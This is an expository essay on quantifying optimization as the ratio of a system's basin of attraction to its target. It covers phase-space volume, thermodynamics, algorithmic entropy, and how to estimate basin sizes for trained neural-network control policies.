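Counting states fails when there are infinitely many. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, by the LessWrong user DragonGod, gives the example of a square-root algorithm that starts from any positive number and ends in a small interval around the root. By count, this target is as large as the basin, because every number in one can be paired with a number in the other, with none left over. Yet the algorithm seems to have done some optimization. Measuring length instead makes the score infinite, because the basin is infinitely long.

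DragonGod proposes measuring both sets by probability. The score is then finite whenever the target has positive probability, but the distribution has to favor some numbers over others. Probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite line, because if every stretch of length 1 had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. Suppose an algorithm reaches an interval 1.25 billionths wide around √2 from every positive start. It scores 31.6 bits if the reference measure is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and 39.5 bits if the mean is 1,000.

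A real computer avoids the problem because it has finitely many states. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint takes the starting configurations of the square-root program to be the floating-point numbers that the computer can represent. Python normally uses 64 bits for each number, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ finite values. These values are much denser near zero, and nearly half are so close to it that the slope is already below the program's stopping threshold, so the program stops at once. About half lie beyond 22.4, and the program diverges when it starts from them. By this count, only 0.8 percent of starts reach √2. The log ratio is 34.7 bits, close to the 34 bits we found using length, but this agreement is partly luck.

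DragonGod also objects to counting states in finite spaces. If the basin has more states than the target but a lower probability, the system was likely to end up in the target anyway. This combination is possible only if part of the target lies outside the basin. In *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, DragonGod defines the "work" of an optimization process as the number of bits by which it moves the state up a ranking, and concludes that no measure of optimization is intrinsic to the process, because one always has to specify the states, their probabilities and the objective. An observer can therefore include known influences in the probabilities. For example, to isolate the contribution of AI systems to some result, one could include the effect of human researchers.

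### Closed systems can't shrink a set of states

Physics singles out a measure for closed mechanical systems, but by that measure no such system can have a basin larger than its target.

In classical mechanics, the exact state of a system consists of the position and momentum of every particle. The space of all such states is called *phase space*. For one particle on a line, it is a plane with position x on one axis and momentum p on the other. By *Liouville's theorem*, a region of phase space may change shape as its states evolve, but its volume stays the same.

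*Evolution of Phase Space Probabilities*, a set of course notes, explains the theorem using a tiny rectangle of width δx and height δp. The width grows if particles on the right move faster than those on the left, and the height grows if particles with more momentum gain it faster than those with less. The area therefore changes at the relative rate

∂(dx/dt)/∂x + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p.

In a closed system, the energy H(x, p) determines how position and momentum change, through dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x. Substituting these into the divergence of the flow, ∂(dx/dt)/∂x + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p, gives ∂²H/∂x∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂x, which is zero, so any stretching in position exactly cancels the squeezing in momentum.

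Now suppose every state in a basin ends up in the target. After an hour, the starting states that have arrived for good occupy a region inside the target with the same volume as before, so their original volume can't exceed the target's. The same is true for any longer time, so the volume of the whole basin can't exceed the target's either, and the log ratio is at most zero. The machine that turns over every second coin scored zero for the same reason, since it never sends two starting states to the same state.

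This conflicts with Flint's definition, which requires a physically closed system and a target smaller than the basin. Flint discusses a different difficulty, that anything sealed in a chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into uniform gas. He suggests either setting a time limit or assuming an external power source. A time limit doesn't solve the volume problem, because volume stays the same at every moment. An external power source can solve it, but only by opening the system, and only if heat can also leave.

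Blurring the states doesn't help, because a region's blurred size tends to grow, and convergence requires a region that shrinks. The entropy of a probability distribution over exact states is constant in a closed system, which seems to contradict the second law of thermodynamics. *Convergence, and lack of convergence, of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (2024) recounts that Gibbs proposed to resolve this by *coarse-graining*, or dividing phase space into cells and recording only which cell the system is in. A compact region tends to stretch into thin filaments that pass through more and more cells, so its blurred size grows while its true volume stays the same.

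Giving cells of different volumes the same weight can make a closed system appear to converge. In the gas of 100 molecules, the number of molecules in the left half of the box can take 101 values, 21 of which are from 40 to 60. The gas scores 2.3 bits for spreading out if each of these values counts equally, but only 0.05 bits if each arrangement of molecules counts equally.

### The ball and its heat

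Liouville's theorem doesn't apply to a ball that friction brings to rest at the bottom of a valley from any starting point. Without friction, the ball would keep rolling back and forth. Suppose the ball moves along a line and friction slows it at a rate of γ times its speed. Friction adds −γ to the rate of change above, so the size of a region of the ball's possible positions and momenta shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt). If γ is 0.1 per second, the region halves in size every 6.9 seconds and shrinks by 20 bits in about 139 seconds.

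The ball alone isn't a closed system, because friction passes its energy to atoms in the ground and air. *Liouville's Theorem and the Foundation of Classical Mechanics* describes a block sliding to a stop on a table. Blocks with different initial speeds seem to reach the same final state, but the difference survives in atomic motions too small for an observer to track.

We can estimate how large this hidden part is. A one-kilogram ball on a rim 10 meters above the bottom has about 98 joules of energy to lose. If the ground is at 300 kelvins, that heat raises the ground's entropy by 98/300, or 0.33 joules per kelvin, which equals about 3.4 × 10²² bits. The ball's position becomes only about 20 bits more certain, so nearly all the states of ball and ground with the same total energy have the ball at the bottom. By phase-space volume, the ball resembles Flint's universe, whose target takes up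 almost the whole space.

The target is small only if we measure part of the state, such as the ball's position. One of Flint's formulations allows this, since it refers to the configuration of "some part of the universe". He also notes that a ball in a valley converges along some dimensions but not others, and says he doesn't know whether dynamical systems theory studies such attractors. Kosoy replies in a review that they are ordinary attractors with fewer dimensions than the space around them. This is correct for the ball with friction if we leave out the atoms that receive the heat. In the closed system, which includes those atoms, a set with fewer dimensions has zero volume, so it can't attract a region with positive volume. The only part of the state that converges there is the ball's position and momentum.

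### Three ways to lower the entropy of a part

If optimization happens only in part of a system, the rest has to compensate. Daniel C, who works with Ebtekar, describes three ways this can happen in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025). He divides the world into an agent, the object it optimizes and the environment.

First, the agent can release heat into the environment. The piston that pushes 100 gas molecules into the left half of a box removes 100 bits of uncertainty about their positions. If the gas stays at room temperature, at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat must leave it for each bit removed. The ball releases far more heat than this minimum, so the heat is a poor measure of the number of bits.

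Second, the agent can move the uncertainty into its own memory. In a thought experiment, *Maxwell's demon* watches gas molecules and opens a small door only when a molecule would pass from left to right. Eventually all the molecules are on the right. Each molecule may have started on either side, but under reversible laws the complete final state must still determine which. The demon's memory must therefore record each molecule's starting side. For 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, that takes 100 bits.

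Third, the agent can use information that it already has. If its memory holds a copy of the object's state, it can use the copy to reset the object without creating entropy anywhere else. The second method amounts to making a copy and then using it. For a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the entropies are:

| Stage | Object | Memory | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory blank | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
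| After copying | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After resetting the object | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

After copying, the joint entropy is only 1 bit because the object and the memory always match. The agent then flips the object if the memory contains a 1 and leaves it alone otherwise. The object always ends at 0, and the memory still holds the object's starting value.

The score therefore depends on where we draw the boundary. The object alone scores 1 bit here, but the object and memory together score zero. The machine in the last section moved an object from any of 1,024 positions to the correct one and stayed in its only working setting. No closed system could do this, because that would send 1,024 states to one. The machine has to release at least 10 bits of entropy into something the example left out.

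Patterns in the object's state can reduce how much information must be stored or released. If a short program can describe the molecules' starting arrangement, the demon can store that program instead of a separate record for each molecule. Similarly, an agent that releases waste into the environment can compress it first, but must do so before the waste mixes with its surroundings and loses its pattern.

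### Algorithmic entropy

The entropies in the table are properties of a probability distribution, so we have to decide whose distribution to use. Daniel C asks whether an outside observer could change a demon's capacity to sort gas by changing their own beliefs about the demon's memory. That seems absurd, since the capacity depends on how much of the memory is free.

Ebtekar and Hutter use a definition by Péter Gács that applies to a single state and needs no distribution. They divide phase space into cells and define the *algorithmic entropy* of a cell x as

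S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that identifies the cell, and π(x) is the cell's phase-space volume. The first term counts the bits needed to name the cell, and the second counts the bits needed to locate a state inside it. With large cells, such as one for each temperature and pressure, the first term is tiny and the second is essentially the ordinary entropy of thermodynamics. With tiny cells of equal volume, the first term does nearly all the work. For the vast majority of states the two give nearly the same total, but a state with a hidden pattern has a lower total with tiny cells.

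Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate the difference with a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. After the flip, the robot can do either a full charge's worth of work or none, and the algorithmic entropy of its actual state shows which. An observer who averages over both outcomes calculates about half a charge's worth.

They also prove a version of the second law. If the system's next cell depends only on its current one, large decreases in total algorithmic entropy are extremely unlikely. For example, a decrease of a little over 1,000 bits has a probability of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. As with phase-space volume, optimization can therefore lower the entropy of only a part of the system.

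A small target can have high algorithmic entropy, however. Suppose a machine always leaves a row of a million coins in the same random-looking sequence. Its log ratio is a million bits, but the coins' complexity is about a million bits both before and after. The convergence appears only if we describe the coins together with the machine, which must contain the sequence in some form. The joint description falls from about two million bits to one million, because afterwards the machine's description also covers the coins. (The missing million bits leave as heat.) Daniel C argues that the important quantity is this overlap between the descriptions of the agent and the object, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

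The length of a description depends on the programming language, as we saw when counting the bits needed to name a target. Ebtekar and Hutter consider this dependence negligible in physics. Even if a translator between two languages were 12 gibibytes long, or about 100 billion bits, the entropies calculated in those languages would differ by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That difference is tiny compared with the 0.33 joules per kelvin from the ball's heat, but 100 billion bits is enormous compared with the ball's score of 19.9 bits. Even a one-kilobyte translator, which is much more realistic, would be about 8,000 bits long. Algorithmic entropy may therefore give a nearly objective account of heat and work while leaving most of the scores we have calculated undetermined.

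Nobody can compute a state's complexity exactly. The length of any program that prints the state is an upper limit on its complexity, but no general method can prove a high lower limit. If one could, a short program could use that method to find and print the first state with a provably high complexity. That program would be a short description of the state, which contradicts the proof.

Ebtekar and Hutter argue that any useful substitute must have the same defect. Suppose a program could find high lower bounds on some other entropy. A short program could then produce a state with high entropy of that kind. Someone with the short program could use it to make a second copy of the state, use the copy to erase the original, and run the program backward to remove the copy. The entropy would fall to almost nothing with no increase elsewhere, so this kind of entropy would not obey the second law.

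The remaining choice is how to divide phase space into cells. The proofs assume cells for which the system's past doesn't matter. It is an open question when real systems come close to this. Temperature and pressure are enough to describe many gases but not a computer, which can hold different data at the same temperature and pressure.

### Does the score describe the world or the observer?

Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether a score based on probabilities can describe anything outside the observer's mind. One form of this worry, discussed earlier, is that an optimizer's results stop being surprising to someone who understands it. A commenter compared the worry to an old puzzle about entropy. If entropy measures only our uncertainty, then ice cubes seem to melt because we become less certain of their state, which can't be right.

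Altair replied to this puzzle by remarking that an ice cube is simpler than the same amount of liquid water. He considers this difference a fact about the ice. A simple state is easier to know, even if no one has observed it, because someone who observed a few bits of it could predict much of the rest.

Another commenter doubted that any measure could avoid a prior assumption about which outcomes to expect. Trying to do without one, they argued, would amount to choosing a particular prior while "pretending it is 'objective'". The mathematics partly supports this. Ebtekar and Hutter point out that their formula is the usual entropy of a state with the state's probability replaced by 2^(−K(x)). This amounts to a prior that favors states with short descriptions. The prior depends on the language chosen for the descriptions, though it isn't any person's belief.

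Daniel C gives a different answer. An observer's beliefs are physically stored in a brain or another device. When an observer learns what is in the demon's memory, the two memories share information, which the observer can use to help clear the demon's memory. The demon really has more capacity with the observer's help. On this view, two observers may disagree about the entropy because they are in different physical relations to the demon.

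This is persuasive for entropy as a capacity to do work, but less helpful for comparing optimizers, where the question is usually how difficult the target was to reach. Once we fix the states, the measure and the target, the log ratio is a fact about the system that an observer can get wrong. But the choice of measure is harder to defend as a fact about the world. Physics singles out phase-space volume, but by that measure no closed system scores above zero. To get a positive score, someone has to decide which part of the system to measure.

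### Comparisons that survive a change of measure

Some results hold in every measure. A capped bottle always scores zero. If system A's basin contains system B's basin and A's target lies inside B's target, then A scores at least as high as B, provided that none of these sets has zero or infinite size.

The square-root programs show why the sets matter and not just their sizes. The original program and the sloppy one follow the same trajectories until the sloppy one stops. If the sloppy program gets near √2 from some starting point, so does the original, and the original's target lies inside the sloppy one's. The original therefore scores at least as high in any measure.

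The program with shorter steps has a basin ten times as long as the original's, but its basin doesn't contain all of the original's. From a start of −20, the original overshoots zero and ends at √2, while the program with shorter steps goes to −√2. If nearly all starts were close to −20, the original would score higher.

Even when the sets aren't nested, a large lead can survive a change of measure. If all the measures under consideration give weights that differ by a factor of at most 2ᵏ, each score can change by at most k bits. A lead of more than 2k bits will then survive, or more than k bits if both systems have the same target. For two balls in valleys with slopes of at most 45 degrees, switching between map area and ground area can't reverse a lead of more than one bit. Switching from area to distance can, because the ratio between the weights is unbounded near the lowest point.

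Success rates don't depend on how we label positions, as long as the starts come from a fixed procedure and there is a clear test for success. Suppose we release balls by a stated method, and 90 percent reach the target with a robot present and 10 percent without it. Those rates, and their relative entropy of about 2.5 bits, are the same whether we record positions in meters, areas or cubes. They still depend on how we release the balls and on what counts as the absence of the robot, but anyone can state those choices and repeat the experiment.

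## How would both sizes be measured for a trained control policy?

A *control policy* is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Training one usually means adjusting a neural network until its actions work well. The *plant* is the thing the policy controls, such as a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The policy and plant together form one dynamical system, so we can estimate its basin by starting it in many states and seeing where it ends up.

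### Estimating the basin from random starts

The method comes from Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, which introduced the idea of basin stability that researchers now apply to power grids. They objected to judging a stable state only by how it recovers from a tiny push. One of their examples is a simple model of the Amazon rainforest, where C is the share of the land covered by trees. Above a critical level of cover, C changes at the rate

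r(1 − C)C − xC,

where r is the growth rate and x the death rate. Below the critical level only the death term remains, and the forest turns into savanna.

Suppose r is 1 and x is 0.2, so the forest settles at 80 percent cover. If a drier climate raises the critical level from 20 to 70 percent, the share of starting levels that lead to forest falls from 80 to 30 percent. But the forest recovers from a tiny loss at a rate of r − x, or 0.8, in both climates, so someone who measured only that rate would see no change until the forest was gone.

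To estimate a basin fraction for a policy, we can follow the same steps:

1. Choose a distribution of starting states, such as a uniform distribution over a box.
2. Draw N starts from it independently.
3. From each start, run the policy and plant together until a time limit.
4. Count the M runs that reach the target and stay there. The estimate is M/N.

Each run either succeeds or fails, so the standard error is

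√( p(1 − p)/N ),

where p is the basin fraction. With 500 starts it is never more than about 0.022. Schultz points out that the number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula. A robot with twelve state variables needs no more starts than a pendulum with two, although each run may take longer. The method also works for basins with thin arms, as in the ring of oscillators.

Small basins need more starts because the error must be small relative to the basin's size. Estimating a basin fraction of 0.87 to within a tenth of its value takes 15 starts, while a fraction of 0.01 takes about 9,900.

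The formula also fails when every run succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016), which used 200 runs for each node of a power-grid model, addressed this problem with the Agresti–Coull method. In its common form, this correction adds two successes and two failures before the calculation. For 200 successes in 200 runs, it gives an estimated success rate of 0.990 with an error of 0.007.

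Starts that depend on each other provide less information than independent ones. *Multistability in the Duffing–Holmes oscillator* (2026) uses 4,096 starts for each setting of a driven oscillator, but they come in symmetric pairs, so only half need a simulation. The standard error is about 0.011, the same as for 2,048 independent starts.

Some policies choose their actions partly at random, so runs from the same start may succeed one time and fail the next. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) extends basin stability to such systems. One run from each random start is still enough to estimate the overall success rate, with the same standard error. Estimating how reliable a particular start is requires repeated runs from it.

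The measured basin size also depends on the chosen time limit. A run that needs 30 seconds to reach the target counts as a failure if the limit is 20, even though it starts in the basin. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* includes the return time in the measure, which is sensible for a robot that has to recover before it hits something.

Rounding errors in a simulation can send a run to the wrong place. Schultz suggests repeating the estimate at lower numerical precision. If the two estimates differ by less than the standard error, rounding probably isn't a problem.

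### What studies of learned controllers measure

Many researchers who train neural-network controllers use a Lyapunov function, which decreases along trajectories, to prove that the basin has at least a certain size. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. A separate program searched for states where the function did not decrease and added them to the training data, until it could prove that no such states remained.

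Their baseline was the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard controller designed as if the plant were linear near the target. Their certified regions were 300 to 600 percent larger than LQR's on plants that included a pendulum, a path-following vehicle and a hovering fan.

The proof leaves out a small disc around the target, where rounding errors make it hard to check that the function decreases. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) gives the disc's radius as 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the vehicle, and notes that such a proof shows only that the plant reaches the disc. The whole disc therefore has to count as the target. Chang and colleagues proved their pendulum's function valid out to a distance of 6. Even if the certified region filled that whole circle, the log ratio would be log₂(6²/0.2²), or 9.8 bits.

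The unchecked disc can hide a mistake. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the published code for the vehicle always outputs zero at the target state, although staying on the curved path requires steering. The vehicle therefore can't stay at the state the proof is supposed to be about.

Li and colleagues also come closest to reporting the size of a target. They prove that every trajectory from an outer region enters a small inner region and stays there, and they give the volumes of both. If we treat the inner region as the target, its share of the outer region determines the log ratio:

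| Plant | Outer region, best earlier method | Outer region, Li and colleagues | Inner region's share of outer | Log ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 488 | 2,947 | 0.012% | 13.0 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 306 | 1,169 | 0.016% | 12.6 |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 24 | 122 | 0.03% | 11.7 |
| Path tracking, small steering limit | 15 | 74 | 0.08% | 10.3 |
| Cart-pole | 0.9 | 306 | 0.003% | 15.0 |

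The volumes are averages over several training runs, in each plant's own units, while the shares come from single examples. A cart-pole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. The strong motor can exert about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum, and the weak motor can exert only 2 percent more than that gravitational torque. The strong motor's region is 2.5 times as large as the weak motor's, but its inner region is also about twice as large, so the two log ratios are nearly equal.

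These scores depend on what could be proved about the policy as well as on the policy itself. A better verification program might certify a smaller inner region for the same network, which would raise the score without changing the pendulum's behavior.

The outer regions have the same problem. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) describes a way to enlarge a certified region step by step without retraining the controller. Real basins are often larger than the certified ones. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) found that a pendulum reached the upright position from starting states outside its certified region, and *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) found the same for many starting states. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*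 (2026), a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height also had a larger region of attraction than the theory guaranteed.

Volumes can also be misleading when there are many dimensions. Li and colleagues modeled a quadrotor drone with six state variables and found a region about 150,000 times as large as the best earlier one, although they checked it by searching for counterexamples and did not prove it. If both targets were the same size, this would add 17 bits. But a region only has to be about 7.3 times as wide in each of the six dimensions to have 150,000 times the volume.

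They also drew 50 million points to measure the quadrotor's inner region, and none landed in it. The log ratio is still finite, but this sample gives only a lower bound on it. If the points were uniform over the final training box, roughly 78,000 of them would have landed in the outer region. With no hits among those 78,000, the inner region could still fill about 3/78,000 of the outer region, so the log ratio is probably at least 14.7 bits. It is better to calculate a small target's volume directly where possible.

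The state space also needs checking for physical states that are counted more than once. In the final training box that Li and colleagues list for the strong-motor pendulum, the angle runs from −30 to 30 radians, nearly ten full turns, and the speed from −120 to 120 radians per second. A pendulum that has turned once is back where it started. If we count each position once, the states in that range of speeds have a total area of 2π × 240, or about 1,508. The reported region has an area of 2,947, so it must count many physical states more than once. Counting turns separately makes sense for an arm with a cable that can twist, but not for a freely turning pendulum.

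Other studies use spaces that are easier to interpret. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits its pendulum to one full circle and to speeds between −3 and 3, and adds an outside torque that keeps changing. It reports a much larger safe region for its controllers than for LQR or the method of Chang and colleagues. In one test, from 200 starts on the edge of a certified region, its controllers also used less effort on average (256) than the method of Chang and colleagues (303) or LQR (354), a difference that neither basin size nor target size would show.

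*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests policies from a sample of starting states instead of proving that they succeed from a whole region. It compares policies trained on a simplified linear model of a cart and pendulum with policies trained on a more realistic model of the laboratory equipment. Each run lasts 40 seconds. On the realistic model, the policy trained on that model succeeded from a clearly larger region than the policy trained on the linear model.

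The study began with 5,000 uniform starts and then added more around the ones that had succeeded, for a total of 80,979. This is a good way to find the basin's edge, but the share of successes among all 80,979 would overestimate the basin fraction, because the added starts are concentrated where the policy works. Only the uniform starts give an unbiased estimate of the fraction.

### Checking every start

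Sampling is unnecessary if the state space is small enough. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained policies to walk across small grids to any given goal cell, rewarding them only for arriving. Dash then ran each trained policy from every cell for every goal, which gives the exact basins.

On an open 8-by-8 grid, the most successful method reached the goal in fewer than half of cases on average. Its success rate ranged from 15 to 70 percent across 20 training runs that differed only in their random numbers. One trained network's score may therefore be a poor measure of the training method.

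In 54 percent of the cases across all the grids, a rival cell or cycle of cells had a basin that covered at least half the grid and was larger than the intended goal's. In these cases the goal's basin covered 8.4 percent of the grid on average and the largest rival basin covered 73 percent, so an observer who inferred the target only from behavior would choose the rival. On a grid with 64 cells, those shares would give the goal a log ratio of 2.4 bits and a single rival cell 5.6 bits.

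It would be a mistake to read much purpose into that rival. The largest basin of a random map covers about 76 percent of its states on average, so a policy that had learned almost nothing might do something similar. (The comparison is loose, because these policies can move only to neighboring cells.)

Dash also separates reaching the goal within the time limit from reaching it eventually. Almost all of the average gap between the two comes from counting the goal cell as part of its own basin, so the failing policies were usually stuck rather than just slow.

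Checking the cells next to the goal takes little computation and can reveal this kind of failure. A policy can enter the goal only from a neighboring cell, so if it steps onto the goal from none of them, the goal's basin is just the goal itself. On the 8 by 8 grid, Dash predicted that a policy would succeed from less than a quarter of starts whenever it stepped onto the goal from at most half of the neighboring cells. About 92 percent of those predictions were right, and they identified 93 percent of the failures. A policy can pass this check and still fail, since every neighboring cell may lead to the goal while distant cells lead elsewhere.

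### An invented pendulum

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate both sizes. A trained policy swings a pendulum up and balances it. The angle can be anywhere on the full circle and the speed anywhere from −8 to 8 radians per second, so the state space has an area of 2π × 16, or 100.5. A run succeeds if the pendulum ends within 0.1 radians and 0.5 radians per second of resting upright and stays there. The target has an area of 0.2 × 1, or 0.2, which is about 0.2 percent of the space.

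Suppose 870 of 1,000 uniform random starts succeed. The basin fraction is 0.87 with a standard error of about 0.011, and the log ratio is

log₂(0.87 / 0.00199) ≈ 8.8 bits.

The sampling error changes this score by only about 0.02 bits. Other changes matter more or less than one might expect:

| Change | Log ratio (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| Success rate rises from 0.87 to 0.97 | 8.9 |
| Both widths of the target halve, with the same successes | 10.8 |
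| Range of starting speeds doubles, with the same success rate | 9.8 |

The improved policy fails less than a quarter as often but gains only 0.16 bits, because failures barely lower the log ratio. Halving the target's widths adds 2 bits without any change to the policy, provided every successful run still ends inside the smaller target.

With its motor removed, the pendulum swings with friction and scores higher than the trained policy if the target is a region of the same size around hanging straight down. It reaches this target from essentially every start, so it scores log₂(1/0.00199), or 9.0 bits. Relative entropy gives the same order, with 7.2 bits for the policy and 9.0 for the undriven pendulum.

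A time limit can reverse the ranking. Suppose the limit is 20 seconds, the pendulum is a weight on a light rod one meter long, and friction slows it at a rate of 0.1 times its speed. The undriven pendulum's swings shrink by a factor of about 2.7 in that time, so it has to start with a swing of at most 0.27 radians to be inside the target by the deadline and stay there. Such starts cover about 0.7 percent of the space, so its score falls to about 1.9 bits. If the trained policy needs less than 20 seconds, its score stays at 8.8 bits. With a limit of two minutes, nearly every undriven run would settle in time, and the undriven pendulum would again have the higher score.

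It is more useful to compare both systems on the same target, because a user who wants the pendulum upright doesn't care how fast it comes to hang down. With the motor off, a pendulum that starts near upright falls over, so its basin fraction for the upright target is zero, compared with 0.87 under the policy. For the hanging target, the pendulum succeeds from nearly every start with the motor off, so a policy can barely increase the basin fraction.

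### What to report

A report on the invented pendulum could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target | Within 0.1 rad and 0.5 rad/s of upright for the last 5 seconds |
| How the target was found | Final states of 500 separate runs |
| Starts | Uniform over the full circle and from −8 to 8 rad/s |
| Time limit | 20 seconds |
| Basin fraction | 0.87 ± 0.011, from 1,000 starts |
| Target's share of the space | 0.2% |
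| Motor off | 0 of 1,000 runs succeed |
| Random torque | 0 of 1,000 runs succeed |
| Angle sensor reads 0.06 rad too high | 0 of 1,000 runs succeed |
| Each network weight changed by up to 5% | 0.71 ± 0.014 |

The observer uses the 500 separate runs to set the target, so that it isn't fitted to the results being scored. Suppose 435 runs end close to upright and the other 65 end with the pendulum spinning. The observer can draw a box around the upright group, fix it, and then score the policy on 1,000 new starts. If the box were too tight, some of the new runs would miss it. A fuller report should list the spinning runs separately, because they show a second attractor that the designer probably didn't intend.

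Random torque tests whether the target is so easy that almost any motor activity reaches it, which switching the motor off can't test. If the target is that easy, the trained policy contributes little to reaching it. If none of 1,000 random-torque runs succeeds, a success rate above about 0.3 percent is unlikely, though success may still be possible.

The last two rows cover damage that can't be described as a change in angle or speed. The sensor row shows how a small error can cause complete failure. Suppose that near upright the policy pushes back in proportion to the angle it reads, and twice as hard as gravity would pull the pendulum away at that angle. If the sensor reads 0.06 radians too high, the two forces balance when the pendulum leans 0.12 radians in the direction opposite to the error, just outside the target. Every run that used to succeed now fails, although the pendulum still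 settles as precisely as before. Recording where the failed runs ended would reveal this immediately, and the repair might be as simple as recalibrating the sensor.

For the weights, one can borrow a method from *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016), which draws a system's parameter values and starting states at random. It uses between 100 and 1,000 draws for each range of parameter values and shows how the chance of reaching each attractor varies with the parameter. For a policy, one could plot the success rate against the size of random changes to its weights.

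An average over random changes can still miss a rare change that ruins the policy. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* gives an algorithm for finding the shortest way out of a basin, and a similar search could look for the smallest change to the weights that makes the policy fail. The size of any such change it finds is an upper limit on how much damage the policy is sure to withstand, since a better search might find a smaller change that also makes it fail.
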